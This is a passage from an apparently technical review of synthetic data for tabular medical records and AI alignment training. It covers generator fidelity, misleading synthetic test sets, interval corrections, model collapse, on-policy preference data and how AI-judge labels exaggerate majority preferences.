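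Part of the cause may be how Decruyenaere and colleagues tuned CTGAN. They chose its settings by comparing each synthetic column with the matching real one and averaging the results, which doesn't measure whether links between columns are lost. Synthpop, a program for sequential regression, also had an advantage because the researchers specified which variables affect which. But the Bayesian network was given the same information and still lost more than half of both effects. It cut age into bins, which left few patients to learn from in each combination of age, stage and therapy.

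Generators can also create a relationship that is absent from their training data. Ganev and colleagues trimmed the census data so that exactly half of the men and half of the women earned more than $50,000. They did the same for long stays in the hospital data. They then measured the mutual information between sex and outcome, which is zero when sex doesn't help predict the outcome. At epsilons of 0.1 and below, PATE-GAN's records showed a link in both datasets. DP-WGAN kept the value closest to zero, and PrivBayes also kept it near zero, apart from a few noisy results at the same epsilons. A model trained on the PATE-GAN records could learn to predict income from sex, although sex was useless for this in the trimmed data.

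In *Analysis of the Deployment of Models Trained on Private Tabular Synthetic Data* (2021), Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues found that synthetic data brought back a racial gap in predictions after the real data had been corrected. They changed some of the labels in data on prisoners who reoffend to remove racial bias. A model trained on the corrected records predicted that 49% of Black people and 46% of white people would reoffend. They then used PrivBayes, with an epsilon of 10, to generate synthetic records from the corrected data. The model trained on the synthetic records predicted 59% for Black people and 30% for white people.

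Privacy noise is unlikely to be the cause, because at an epsilon of 0.1, which adds far more noise, the gap was only 3 points. The cause may be that the correction depends on race, earlier crimes and the reoffending label together. After the correction, a Black person and a white person with the same number of earlier crimes could have different labels. If the generator kept the link between earlier crimes and reoffending but dropped the part that depended on race, the old gap would return because the two groups differ in recorded crimes.

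### Records that a classifier can recognize

So far, someone had to know which average or relationship to check. Jiang and colleagues used a more general test. They mixed real and synthetic patients, trained a classifier to tell them apart, and scored it on patients it hadn't seen. With perfect synthetic records and equal numbers of each kind, the classifier could only guess and would be right half the time. They turned its accuracy into a score:

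score = 1 − 2 · |0.5 − accuracy|

A score of 1 means that the classifier can't distinguish synthetic records from real ones, and 0 means that it always can. MedGAN scored 0.056, so the classifier was right about 97% of the time. Yet MedGAN matched the frequencies of diagnosis codes better than the other generators did, with an R² of 0.98. The classifier was right about 93% of the time for CorGAN and 82% to 84% of the time for the three generators that produce sequences of visits.

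The comparison between generators is less reliable than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues used one type of classifier for the two GANs and another for the sequence generators. Accuracy also depends on the mix of records. With all 45,517 real patients and about 10,000 synthetic ones, a classifier that always answered "real" would be right 82% of the time. The results for the sequence generators may therefore mean very little, though the 97% accuracy for MedGAN is well above that baseline.

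Jiang and colleagues suggest that a classifier can tell MedGAN's records from real ones because individual codes have the right frequencies but occur in the wrong combinations. But in their own results, MedGAN came close to the real data on how often each pair of the 50 most common codes occurs in the same patient. It was the best of the five generators on one measure and second to HALO on the other. The artifact could lie in larger combinations or in rare codes. About 4,500 of the real codes never appear in MedGAN's records, so a patient who has any of them must be real. If the classifier relies on those codes, the artifact it detects is the loss of rare cases.

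The classifier may also be picking up something harmless, so its success doesn't prove that a model trained on the synthetic records will make mistakes. The test also needs real records, so the hospital can run it before releasing the data, but an outside researcher can't.

### Why a synthetic test set contains the same errors

An outside researcher will probably train a model on 80% of the synthetic records and test it on the other 20%, as people do with real data. No record is in both parts, so the test looks fair.

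Suppose 60% of patients with a certain gene variant develop a disease. The generator was trained on a small sample in which the share happened to be higher, and 90% of the synthetic patients it produces with the variant have the disease. A model trained on these synthetic records predicts the disease for everyone with the variant. Its predictions are right for 90% of synthetic patients with the variant but only 60% of real ones.

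A test on synthetic patients estimates a model's accuracy on the population the generator produces, but the hospital needs its accuracy on real patients. Testing on a million more synthetic patients would make the estimate more precise without showing how well the model works on real ones. The test also misses relationships that the generator has erased. If therapy has no effect in the training records, it has none in the test records either, so a model that ignores therapy passes.

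This problem can arise whenever one generator supplies both the training data and the test, whether or not the data is meant to protect privacy. It is easy to use one generator for both with alignment data.

### How far synthetic tests are off

To measure the size of the problem, van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, first measured the usual drop in performance from training on synthetic records. They used six datasets. Four held real data on census incomes, breast tumors, prostate cancer patients and Covid-19 patients in Mexico. The other two were artificial, with points arranged in half-moons or circles.

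For most datasets, CTGAN was trained on 2,000 real records and generated 2,000 synthetic ones, which were then used to train a small neural network. The network's mean AUROC on unseen real records was 0.889, compared with 0.927 for the same network trained on real data. Three other kinds of generator also gave lower scores than real data, at 0.900, 0.888 and 0.819.

They then asked how well a researcher without real records could judge such a model. This time they used a deeper version of CTGAN and 5,000 real records, and left out the breast tumors. They split the synthetic records into training and test sets, then compared the model's score on the synthetic test set with its score on real records.

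| Dataset | AUROC on synthetic test | AUROC on real records |
|---|---|---|
| Circles | 0.819 | 0.508 |
| Half-moons | 0.892 | 0.775 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.877 | 0.711 |
| Census income | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| Covid-19 | 0.832 | 0.912 |
| Mean | 0.841 | 0.738 |

On the circles dataset, a model that did no better than chance scored well on the synthetic test. This dataset alone accounts for more than half of the average gap. The synthetic test score was much too high for one of the three real-world datasets, accurate for another and too low for the third. So synthetic tests can overstate or understate a model's performance, and the average overstatement of 0.10 is a poor guide to the error on a particular hospital's data.

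Whether synthetic test scores are too low or too high seems to depend on how closely the generator fits its sample. When van Breugel and colleagues varied the size of CTGAN on the prostate cancer data, small generators gave scores that were slightly too low. A generator that is too simple blurs the relationship between patients' traits and outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to predict for synthetic patients than for real ones. The Covid-19 result may be an example of this. Large generators gave scores that were much too high because they had learned accidental patterns in their sample and reproduced them in both the training and test records. Learning those patterns in training therefore raised the model's test score.

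A hospital that used synthetic scores to choose a generator would go wrong for the same reason. In another test on the prostate cancer data, deeper versions of CTGAN led to much higher scores on synthetic records, but scores on real patients stayed about the same.

Tests on synthetic data can miss unfairness as well as inaccuracy. When Pereira and colleagues trained models on differentially private synthetic records, the models tended to treat groups more unequally on real data than the synthetic tests had indicated.

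### Why the wrong model can win

Researchers often use a test to choose between models, and inflated scores don't affect that choice if every model's score is inflated equally. Van Breugel and colleagues checked this with seven types of model on the prostate cancer data, training each on synthetic records and averaging over 20 runs.

| Model | AUROC on real records | Rank | AUROC on synthetic test | Rank |
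|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.869 | 1 | 0.866 | 4 |
| Small neural network | 0.849 | 2 | 0.867 | 3 |
| Random forest | 0.844 | 3 | 0.873 | 2 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 4 | 0.885 | 1 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.800 | 5 | 0.823 | 6 |
| Support vector machine | 0.781 | 6 | 0.804 | 7 |
| Deep neural network | 0.767 | 7 | 0.849 | 5 |

The synthetic test reverses the order of the top four. Logistic regression, the simplest of the seven models, ranks first on real patients but fourth on synthetic ones. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, goes from fourth to first. The synthetic test inflates the deep neural network's score most, by 0.08, and doesn't inflate logistic regression's at all. Scores varied widely between runs, so I wouldn't put much weight on any model's exact rank, but the more flexible models clearly gained most.

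van Breugel and colleagues give two reasons. A flexible model can copy more of the generator's mistakes, and a test containing the same mistakes gives it credit for doing so. The other reason is congeniality, meaning that the test favors models built like the generator. CTGAN is a neural network, so the boundary between high-risk and low-risk patients in its records probably has the kinds of shapes that neural networks tend to draw. Another deep neural network can reproduce those shapes closely.

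The evidence for congeniality is weaker than the evidence for flexibility. CTGAN learns what patients with a given outcome look like, while the tested models predict the outcome from the patient. As van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge, these are different tasks, and a network trained for one needn't produce patterns that suit a network trained for the other. In the table, the synthetic test overrates the small neural network by only 0.02, compared with 0.05 for XGBoost, which isn't a neural network. Repeating the comparison with a generator made of decision trees would show whether similarity between the generator and the tested model matters. The same question applies to alignment data, where a judge model may favor responses from related models.

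Generating more synthetic records made model selection worse. When van Breugel and colleagues increased the synthetic dataset from 500 to 20,000 records, the models' ranking on real patients didn't change, but the synthetic test increasingly overrated the random forest and the deep neural network. With more examples, these models could learn the generator's errors in greater detail.

### Training and testing on several generators

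van Breugel and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require outsiders to see real data. The hospital trains the same kind of generator several times from different random starting points and releases a separate dataset from each. A researcher trains one model per dataset and averages their predictions. To test a model, the researcher uses the datasets that it wasn't trained on.

This works to the extent that the generators make different mistakes. If one exaggerates the risk from a gene variant, the others probably don't, so the error shrinks in the average and lowers the model's score in the test.

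| Training method | Mean AUROC on real records |
|---|---|
| One model, one synthetic dataset | 0.889 |
| 20 models, all on the same synthetic dataset | 0.897 |
| One model, 20 datasets merged | 0.912 |
| 5 models, each on its own dataset | 0.920 |
| 20 models, each on its own dataset | 0.929 |
| One model, real records | 0.927 |

Most of the gain comes from using different generators, since 20 models trained on the same synthetic dataset did little better than one. The predictions of those 20 models were also too similar, especially for unusual patients, of whom the generator had few examples. This similarity made the predictions look more certain than they were.

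The tests also improved. With 20 generators, the average estimated AUROC was 0.724, close to the true 0.738, and the seven models ranked in exactly the same order as on real patients. But for the Covid-19 data, the estimate was still 0.10 too low.

Small groups gained most from averaging models. In the Covid-19 data, van Breugel and colleagues looked at the oldest tenth of patients and the rarest category of each trait. For most of these groups, a model trained on one synthetic dataset did worse than a model trained on real records, although the two were comparable overall. The average of 20 models, each trained on a different synthetic dataset, did better than the model trained on real records. Averaging smooths out the quirks of individual models, and the single real-data model didn't have that benefit. The synthetic data couldn't have held more information, because all 20 generators learned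 from the same real patients. Averaging 20 models trained on the real records would have been a fairer comparison.

The method can't remove a mistake that every generator makes. CTGAN erased the effect of therapy on average across 200 runs, so 20 CTGANs would mostly produce data in which therapy has no effect. Twenty Bayesian networks with the same overly wide range would all inflate the hospital charges. Using different kinds of generator might help, but van Breugel and colleagues left that for later work.

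Using several generators also weakens privacy, because the epsilons of separate releases add up. To keep the total at 1, each of 20 generators can have an epsilon of only 0.05. In a table with Laplace noise, that makes the noise in every cell 20 times larger than with a single generator.

### Why error bars are too narrow

Even when a generator has no systematic error, synthetic records can make researchers too confident. Suppose researchers estimate the average age in a population. The standard error is the typical distance, due to chance, between their estimate and the true average. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true average in 95% of studies.

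With synthetic records, chance enters twice. Let n be the number of real patients, m the number of synthetic ones, and σ the standard deviation of age. The real patients are a random sample of the population, so the average that the generator learns has a variance of σ²/n. The synthetic patients are a random sample from the generator, which adds σ²/m. If θ is the estimate and G is the trained generator, the law of total variance gives

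Var(θ) = Var(E[θ | G]) + E[Var(θ | G)] ≈ σ²/n + σ²/m

A researcher who treats the synthetic patients as real accounts only for the σ²/m and reports a standard error of σ/√m. The correct standard error is larger by a factor of

√(σ²/n + σ²/m) / (σ/√m) = √(1 + m/n)

So the corrected standard error is the naive one times √(1 + m/n). Raab, Nowok and Dibben proposed this correction in 2016, and Decruyenaere and colleagues derived it for a wide class of estimates, including regression coefficients. The correction assumes large samples and a generator whose errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, as they do for a simple statistical model of the right form.

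When m equals n, the factor is √2, or about 1.41. The naive interval extends 1.96 naive standard errors on each side, which is only 1.39 correct standard errors. A normally distributed estimate falls within that distance of the truth about 83% of the time, so the researcher has a 17% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%.

To test this on real data, Decruyenaere and colleagues treated 45,222 people in the census data as the whole population. They repeatedly drew 5,000 of them, generated 5,000 synthetic people and checked whether the 95% interval contained the true value.

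| Data | Average age, naive | Average age, corrected | Effect of age on income, naive | Effect of age on income, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 95.5% | – | 98.0% | – |
| Synthpop | 83.5% | 95.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| CTGAN | 12.2% | 13.2% | 59.4% | 77.2% |

Synthpop's result for average age matches the theory almost perfectly. Age was an easy case because it was the first column and Synthpop just resampled the real ages. Income was the last column, and Synthpop built it from all the earlier synthetic columns, so modeling errors could accumulate. The correction helps for income but isn't enough.

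CTGAN is much worse. Its estimates of mean age were only 1.6% too low on average, but their spread was about 16 times the naive standard error. Multiplying that standard error by 1.41 hardly helps.

### Generating more rows

The formula also shows the effect of generating more synthetic records. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 real patients whose ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, and the generator is as good as the theory assumes. With the real records, the 95% interval for average age would be ±1.24 years.

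| Synthetic patients | Naive interval | Correct interval | How often the naive interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±1.24 years | ±1.75 years | 83% |
| 10,000 | ±0.39 years | ±1.30 years | 45% |
| 100,000 | ±0.12 years | ±1.25 years | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.04 years | ±1.24 years | 5% |

Extra rows have some value because they remove the chance variation from sampling the generator. But the correct interval never gets narrower than the one from the 1,000 real patients, since the synthetic rows contain no new information about the population. The naive interval keeps shrinking as rows are added, and with a million rows it is almost certain to miss the true value.

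AI feedback can lead to the same mistake. In Banerjee and colleagues' pipeline, a judge model voted 32 times on each pair of responses. More votes measure the judge's preference more precisely, but they don't make that preference more likely to match people's.

With deep generators, having more *real* data can also make the intervals less reliable. In *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2024) ran a new simulation with between 50 and 5,000 real patients and an equal number of synthetic ones. A hundredfold increase in patients cuts the spread of estimates from real records to a tenth, but when the records came from CTGAN with default settings, the spread of the estimated average age barely changed. The intervals still narrowed as usual, so they contained the true value less and less often, even after the √(1 + m/n) correction.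 This is probably because training a deep generator balances errors across the whole table without ensuring that any particular average is accurate.

The consequences could be serious in medicine. The 2024 paper also used data from a large stroke trial in which the risk of death was 0.9 percentage points lower with aspirin. Decruyenaere and colleagues repeatedly drew 500 patients from the trial and generated 500 synthetic patients from them. In the first 15 repetitions, the intervals from the real samples all contained the true effect of aspirin, but 7 of the corrected intervals from the synthetic samples did not.

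Their repair adjusts the synthetic records after generation. To correct the average age, the hospital generates a very large number of synthetic patients, compares their average with that of the real patients, and adds the difference to every synthetic age. If the real average is 62 and the generator's is 60, every synthetic patient becomes two years older. In the simulation, the corrected intervals for average age contained the true average close to 95% of the time at every sample size. A more complicated adjustment for a treatment effect worked with one deep generator but fell short with CTGAN.

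The hospital has to know in advance which analysis researchers will run, and it needs the real records to calculate the adjustment. Developers of alignment data often have no matching set of real conversations, so they couldn't calculate an adjustment even if they knew which behavior they wanted to measure.

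## What happens when conditions change or generated data is reused?

Generated data can become less useful after it is generated. For example, a hospital may change its treatments while the synthetic records it released last year still describe the old ones. A developer may also train a second model on the first model's output, then train a third on the second model's output. Both are examples of drift, a growing gap between generated data and the situation in which people use the trained model. Neither depends on privacy noise, so both could affect alignment data.

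### When the world changes

A generator trained on data from one period represents only that period, as the survey *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) points out. It can reproduce seasonal patterns if the records include dates and cover enough time. To represent patients who take a drug that came out later, it needs new data or an assumption about what the drug does.

Real and synthetic records both go out of date. Testing whether synthetic ones do so faster requires four scores, shown here with invented figures.

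| Training data | Accuracy on 2015 patients | Accuracy on 2020 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Real records from 2015 | 80% | 75% |
| Synthetic records from 2015 | 76% | 68% |

In this example, the generator lowers the score by 4 points in 2015, and the passage of time lowers it by 5 points even with real records. Together, these losses would bring the last score down to 71%. Only the further 3-point drop would be evidence that synthetic records become outdated faster than real ones.

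Jang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Applicability of Synthetic Data*, trained models on 30,683 synthetic colorectal cancer patients, which a GAN had generated from the records of three Korean cancer centers. They then tested how well the models predicted which patients at a fourth hospital, in Hwasun, would survive for seven years. For comparison, they also trained models on 1,386 of Hwasun's own patients.

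The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when a model finds most of the patients who die without wrongly flagging many others. Random guessing would score about 0.2 here. The models trained on synthetic records scored between 0.27 and 0.42, and the local models between 0.36 and 0.47. In 12 comparisons with different algorithms and settings, the synthetic-data models scored lower in 10, and 3 of those differences were statistically significant.

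Further training on Hwasun's patients raised the synthetic-trained models' scores to between 0.41 and 0.54. They then significantly outperformed the local models in four comparisons, but in all four the researchers had balanced the training data by discarding survivors, which left the local models with few patients to learn from.

Some of the original shortfall looks like generator error. Cancer had spread along the nerves in 29.4% of Hwasun's patients but 0.7% of the synthetic ones. It's hard to believe that patients differ that much between hospitals. But the three centers may have recorded nerve invasion differently, and Jang and colleagues had no model trained on the centers' real records for comparison. Their study also can't measure change over time, because both datasets cover patients diagnosed between 2009 and 2014.

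Two studies from earlier sections come closer to testing whether models trained on synthetic data become outdated faster than those trained on real data. Stadler and colleagues trained on Texas records from 2013 and tested on patients from 2014. They didn't also test on other patients from 2013, so we can't tell whether the loss from using synthetic records had grown. In the Spanish diabetes study, Ortuño and colleagues broke down their scores by year of diagnosis. Scores were higher for more recent patients, probably because their records were more complete, and the gap between models trained on real and synthetic data stayed small. These results give no sign that the models trained on synthetic data became outdated faster, but the study didn't train on early years and test on later ones.

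*Seq2Synth* (Kwon, Jung and colleagues, 2026) did split its data by date, using sales and mortgage records. It gives no scores for models trained on real records in this test, so the effect of time can't be separated from generator error. But every generator faced the same change over time, so the generators can still be compared with each other. On one set of mortgages, AUROC ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.92 across generators. The worst and best generators scored almost the same (0.900 and 0.899) on a standard measure of fidelity that ignores the order of events. A hospital that relied on this measure could not tell which generator's records would still be useful later.

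None of these studies separates change over time from generator error. But one clear disadvantage of synthetic records is that each update weakens the privacy guarantee, because the epsilons of yearly releases add up.

### Preference data from an older model

In alignment training, the model itself changes. Developers often train it on preference pairs made of responses from another model or an earlier version of the same model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that as training proceeds, the model's own responses look less and less like those in the pairs.

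Suppose the pairs teach a model to prefer a polite answer about warfarin to a rude one. Once the model is always polite, it may still make a different mistake, such as agreeing with users who say their doctor is overcautious. The old pairs contain no examples of this mistake, so more training on them won't correct it.

The mathematics of direct preference optimization (DPO) has a similar effect. If Δ is again the model's learned preference for the chosen response, the strength with which a pair changes the model is proportional to

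1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

where β is a setting that controls how far the model can move from its starting point. At the start Δ is zero and the value is 0.5. When βΔ reaches 4, it is 0.018, so a pair that the model has already learned has almost no further influence.

The remedy is to generate new pairs during training. In online DPO, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become the new pair. Running the reward model throughout training takes a lot of compute. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that takes less, in which developers generate one batch from the current model before training and mix it with existing pairs.

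Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared fresh and static pairs over two rounds of training. The static responses came from UltraFeedback, a public collection written by other models, while the model in training wrote new responses for each fresh round. The same outside preference model labeled both kinds, so differences in labeling can't explain the results. The table shows each model's length-corrected win rate against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge.

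| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) | Zephyr (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 25% | 8% |
| Static | – | 28% | 21% |
| Fresh | – | 34% | 14% |
| Static | Static | 28% | 24% |
| Static | Fresh | 41% | 33% |
| Fresh | Static | 36% | 22% |
| Fresh | Fresh | 45% | 19% |

Llama-3 did better with fresh responses in every comparison. Zephyr, which started out much weaker, gained more from static data in the first round. After that round, another round of static data added 3 points, while a round of fresh data added 12.5. Phi-2, a small model, never gained more from fresh data than from static data, and sometimes got worse with it.

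Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples and later needs good ones. A weak model's own responses may all be poor, so picking the best of them teaches it little. Once the model has improved, its own responses better show what it still gets wrong. Zephyr's reversal supports the idea that static data loses value as the model changes, though Zephyr may already have learned most of what those pairs could teach.

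*CroCo* (2026) found a similar difference in training across languages. EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model, improved in 10 of 14 settings after training on preference pairs made from its own responses. When the pairs came from a 3-billion-parameter model instead, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero. *CroCo* attributes this to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality, but the smaller model's responses may also have been worse.

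Both experiments compare a model's own responses with those of other models. A cleaner test of staleness would use responses from the same model at several earlier stages of training and measure how quickly their value falls.

### Training on a predecessor's output

Drift can also build up when each model is trained on the previous model's output. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) established the name "model collapse" for this. According to Ott's *Context Collapse* (2025), they found that models first lose rare patterns while their average performance looks stable. Later, their outputs become narrower and less accurate, and in extreme cases turn into nonsense.

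The simplest example is a generator that produces single numbers from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Draw n numbers x₁, …, xₙ and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The new mean is the sample average m. The new variance s² is the average squared distance from m, which we can rewrite as

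s² = (1/n) · Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − (m − μ)²

On average, the first term equals σ² and the second equals σ²/n, the variance of a sample average. So the expected new variance is

E[s²] = σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n) · σ²

It is slightly too small because the numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. If we draw n numbers from the fitted distribution, fit again and keep going, the expected variance after t rounds is

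E[σₜ²] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ · σ₀²

With 100 samples per round, each round removes only 1% of the variance, but after 100 rounds about 37% is left. Rare values decline the most. If the mean stays the same, the chance of drawing a value more than three of the original standard deviations away from it falls from one in 370 to about one in 1.4 million.

The 37% overstates how much variance is left in a typical run, because a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average. In half of all runs, less than about 13% is left. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias in each round but doesn't prevent collapse, because random errors multiply. For example, a variance that falls by half and then rises by half ends up at 75% of where it started. Ott proves that the variance shrinks to zero with probability one unless the amount of data grows fast enough or earlier data is kept.

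In the maximum-likelihood example, adding 100 numbers to the sample size each round (100, 200, 300 and so on) is too slow to preserve the variance. Doubling the sample each round keeps the expected variance at about 98% of the original indefinitely.

Real generators have further sources of error. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, note that a model may be too simple to represent the data and that training may fail to find the best fit. They also warn that sampling cutoffs can remove more rare cases in every round.

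### Keeping the real data

In the calculation above, each round discards all earlier data, including the real numbers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) were among the first to analyze the alternative of keeping the real data and adding each synthetic batch to it.

This changes the result dramatically. In round k, the new batch is only 1/k of the pool, so its random error moves the overall average only 1/k as far. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/(nk²) instead of 1 − 1/n. Multiplying these factors over infinitely many rounds gives

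sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

which is about 0.98 for n = 100. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, credit this limit to Kazdan and colleagues (2025). After 100 rounds only 1% of the pool is real, yet nearly all of the variance survives, because the early synthetic batches were still close to the real data and the later ones have little influence.

Some damage remains. The random errors in the mean add up to a variance of nearly

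(σ²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 1.64 · σ²/n

which is 64% more than with the real data alone. This may help explain why researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Xie and Hu report that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse, while Qiao and colleagues use the word for a variance that shrinks to nothing. A model can avoid that fate and still be worse than one trained only on real data.

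### Choosing which outputs to keep

Developers rarely train on everything a model produces. They usually select the best outputs, and this can either cause collapse or prevent it.

Qiao and colleagues studied selection that favors outputs close to a fixed target. For example, if a hospital that mostly treats older people keeps the synthetic patients who look most like its own, younger patients gradually disappear from its data. Qiao and colleagues prove that the average moves to the target and the variance falls to zero. Keeping all earlier data slows this collapse but doesn't prevent it. The proof assumes normal distributions and a starting point already fairly close to the target.

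Selection can narrow the data far faster than resampling. If the distribution is centered on the target and we keep the half of the outputs closest to it, one round leaves 14% of the variance. Resampling 100 numbers takes about 100 rounds to reduce the expected variance to 37% of its original value. Qiao and colleagues' analysis also covers some alignment methods, such as generating several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one.

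Narrowing is sometimes the purpose of training, as when a model learns to answer requests for bomb instructions safely and produces fewer unsafe alternatives. It is dangerous when the target answer fits only some of the people or situations the model will face.

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, found that selection can also correct a generator's mistakes. They fitted a model to real data, used it to generate answers with some random noise, and kept only the answers within a set distance of the truth.

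Suppose the right answer is 10, but the model's answers average 11 with a standard deviation of 2. A checker accepts answers between 9 and 11, which is about a third of them. The accepted answers average roughly 10.08, so a new model trained on them has less than a tenth of the original error. If the model's answers always fell between 10.8 and 11, the checker would accept them all and correct nothing. This is why a moderate amount of randomness can help, as Sheen and Zhou find. When the check is strict enough relative to that randomness, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

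But a stricter check also leaves fewer examples, which makes the new model's estimates noisier. Sheen and Zhou found that this noise can outweigh the benefit of the check when training updates only some of a model's parameters, as developers often do to save money.

These results are consistent with the rule that synthetic data adds no information, because the new information comes from the checker. Sheen and Zhou assume a checker that perfectly measures distance from the truth. This assumption is reasonable when the checker runs tests that code either passes or fails, but much less so when a judge model decides whether advice is considerate.

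### When a model judges its own answers

In the previous example, suppose the model is also the checker. Its estimate is 11, so it accepts everything between 10 and 12. The accepted answers average 11, so the next model makes the same mistake with less variation, and more rounds only reduce the variation further. If an outside judge's estimate is 10.5, repeated training moves the model to 10.5, but no closer to the true answer than that.

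A language model can be better at judging answers than at writing them. It may write a bad answer about ibuprofen and still detect the problem when it compares two answers. Having the model judge its own answers can then help, but only with mistakes it can detect.

Sun and colleagues' experiment used an outside judge and fresh responses in both rounds of training. Llama-3 went from 25% to 34% to 45%, so the second round helped as much as the first. Phi-2 fell from 5.8% to 4.2% and then recovered to 5.6%. The same two-round procedure can therefore produce a large gain or none, depending on the starting model.

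The experiment provides little evidence about self-judging or collapse. A separate preference model labeled the responses, so it could catch mistakes that Llama-3 would have missed in its own responses. Sun and colleagues measured wins and length, not the variety of responses or performance on unusual prompts, so a rising win rate can't rule out the early stage of collapse. Llama-3's responses also became 29% longer over the two rounds, which could be a real improvement or a habit that the preference model rewarded.

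### Does drift transfer?

Stale preference data is a problem in alignment, but tests on synthetic records don't predict it, because those records go out of date when the world changes and not when the model does. The consequences also differ, since static preference pairs mostly meant a missed improvement for Llama-3 rather than a new fault. Developers can replace old pairs without further privacy loss if they can pay for new responses and labels.

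Model collapse is more likely to carry over to alignment training when a model is trained repeatedly on its own output, because the cause is the same. But resampling alone should do little harm to common behavior. With 10,000 examples per round, the normal-distribution formula gives a 0.03% loss of variance after three rounds.

Rare cases are more easily lost. Suppose that one of the 10,000 examples is about warfarin, and each new model writes about warfarin at the rate it appears in that model's training data. The chance that no warfarin example is left is 37% after one round, 53% after two and 63% after three. This applies only if the model writes new prompts each time and the developer discards the old ones. Sun and colleagues took their prompts from an existing dataset, so topics couldn't disappear in this way. In a fully synthetic loop, the model may still retain information about warfarin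 from its original training.

Selection by a biased judge is the more serious risk, since it can narrow responses within a few rounds even when the prompts stay the same. So far this is a prediction from theory, and the theory leaves out that DPO restrains each model by comparing it with a frozen copy. A direct test would run a self-judging loop for several rounds and have people score the model's answers to a fixed set of unusual prompts after each round. If the model's scores for its own answers rose while people's scores fell, collapse would have carried over to alignment training.

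## Do AI-generated preferences misrepresent what people want?

On average, people like a model trained on a judge model's preferences about as much as one trained on human preferences. But judge models tend to pick a clear winner even when people are split, and the usual measures of agreement don't penalize this. Judge models also have their own biases, and they can favor a model trained on text they generated.

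### Equal on average

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one copy of a small language model with preference labels from people and another with labels from PaLM 2, a Google model. Human raters then evaluated the results, much as TSTR tests models trained on synthetic data on real data.

| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the starting model | 71% | 73% |
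| Helpful replies: wins against the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: share that raters found harmless | 88% | 76% |

The small differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, but the AI labels' lead on harmlessness is. When raters compared the two models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness.

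The AI labels matched human labels less closely than these results suggest. With the best prompts, PaLM 2 agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. A much smaller labeler agreed on only 63% of summary pairs, yet the model trained on its labels still beat the starting model 68% of the time. This is probably because random mistakes, unlike mistakes that all lean the same way, mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs.

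The 78% figure also excludes hard cases, because for summaries Lee and colleagues kept only pairs where the human annotator was highly confident. They compare it with an earlier estimate that people agree with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same collection. If that estimate included pairs people were unsure about, the comparison favors the AI.

An overall win rate can also hide unequal treatment. If 70% of raters choose the AI-trained model 56% of the time and the other 30% choose it only 36% of the time, the win rate is exactly 50%, even though the minority clearly got a worse model.

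### How a 70–30 split becomes 95–5

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If r is the score of a response, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Solving for the difference shows that the reward gap is the log of the odds:

r_A − r_B = ln[p / (1 − p)]

where p is the probability that A wins. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing the human probability with an AI one. So what matters is how far the two probabilities differ, and not only whether they favor the same response.

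Suppose developers collect 100 similar pairs, each with a short answer and a detailed one, and a different person labels each pair. If 70 people choose the short answer, the reward gap between the two kinds of answer is ln(70/30) = 0.85. If a judge model labels the same pairs and chooses the short answer 95 times, the gap is ln(95/5) = 2.94. The judge and most people favor the same kind of answer, but the reward model trained on the judge's labels learns a preference about three and a half times as strong.

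Training can then magnify the difference. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result of training is

new odds of A over B = old odds · e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty, as in DPO. Assume that the starting model gives short and detailed answers equally often.

| β | Share of short answers, human labels | Share of short answers, judge's labels |
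|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | Practically 100% |

At a β of 0.1, a common setting for DPO, a model trained to the theoretical optimum would give only about one detailed answer in 4,800, even with accurate human labels. Training usually stops well short of that optimum in practice, but the calculation shows that a minority preference can nearly disappear even when the judge makes no errors, because the method rewards whichever answer wins more often.

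Agreement rates would make this judge look good. Two people chosen at random agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of these pairs, while the judge agrees with a random person on 0.95 · 0.7 + 0.05 · 0.3 = 68%. The judge scores higher because it exaggerates the majority view.

### Judges stay decisive when people disagree

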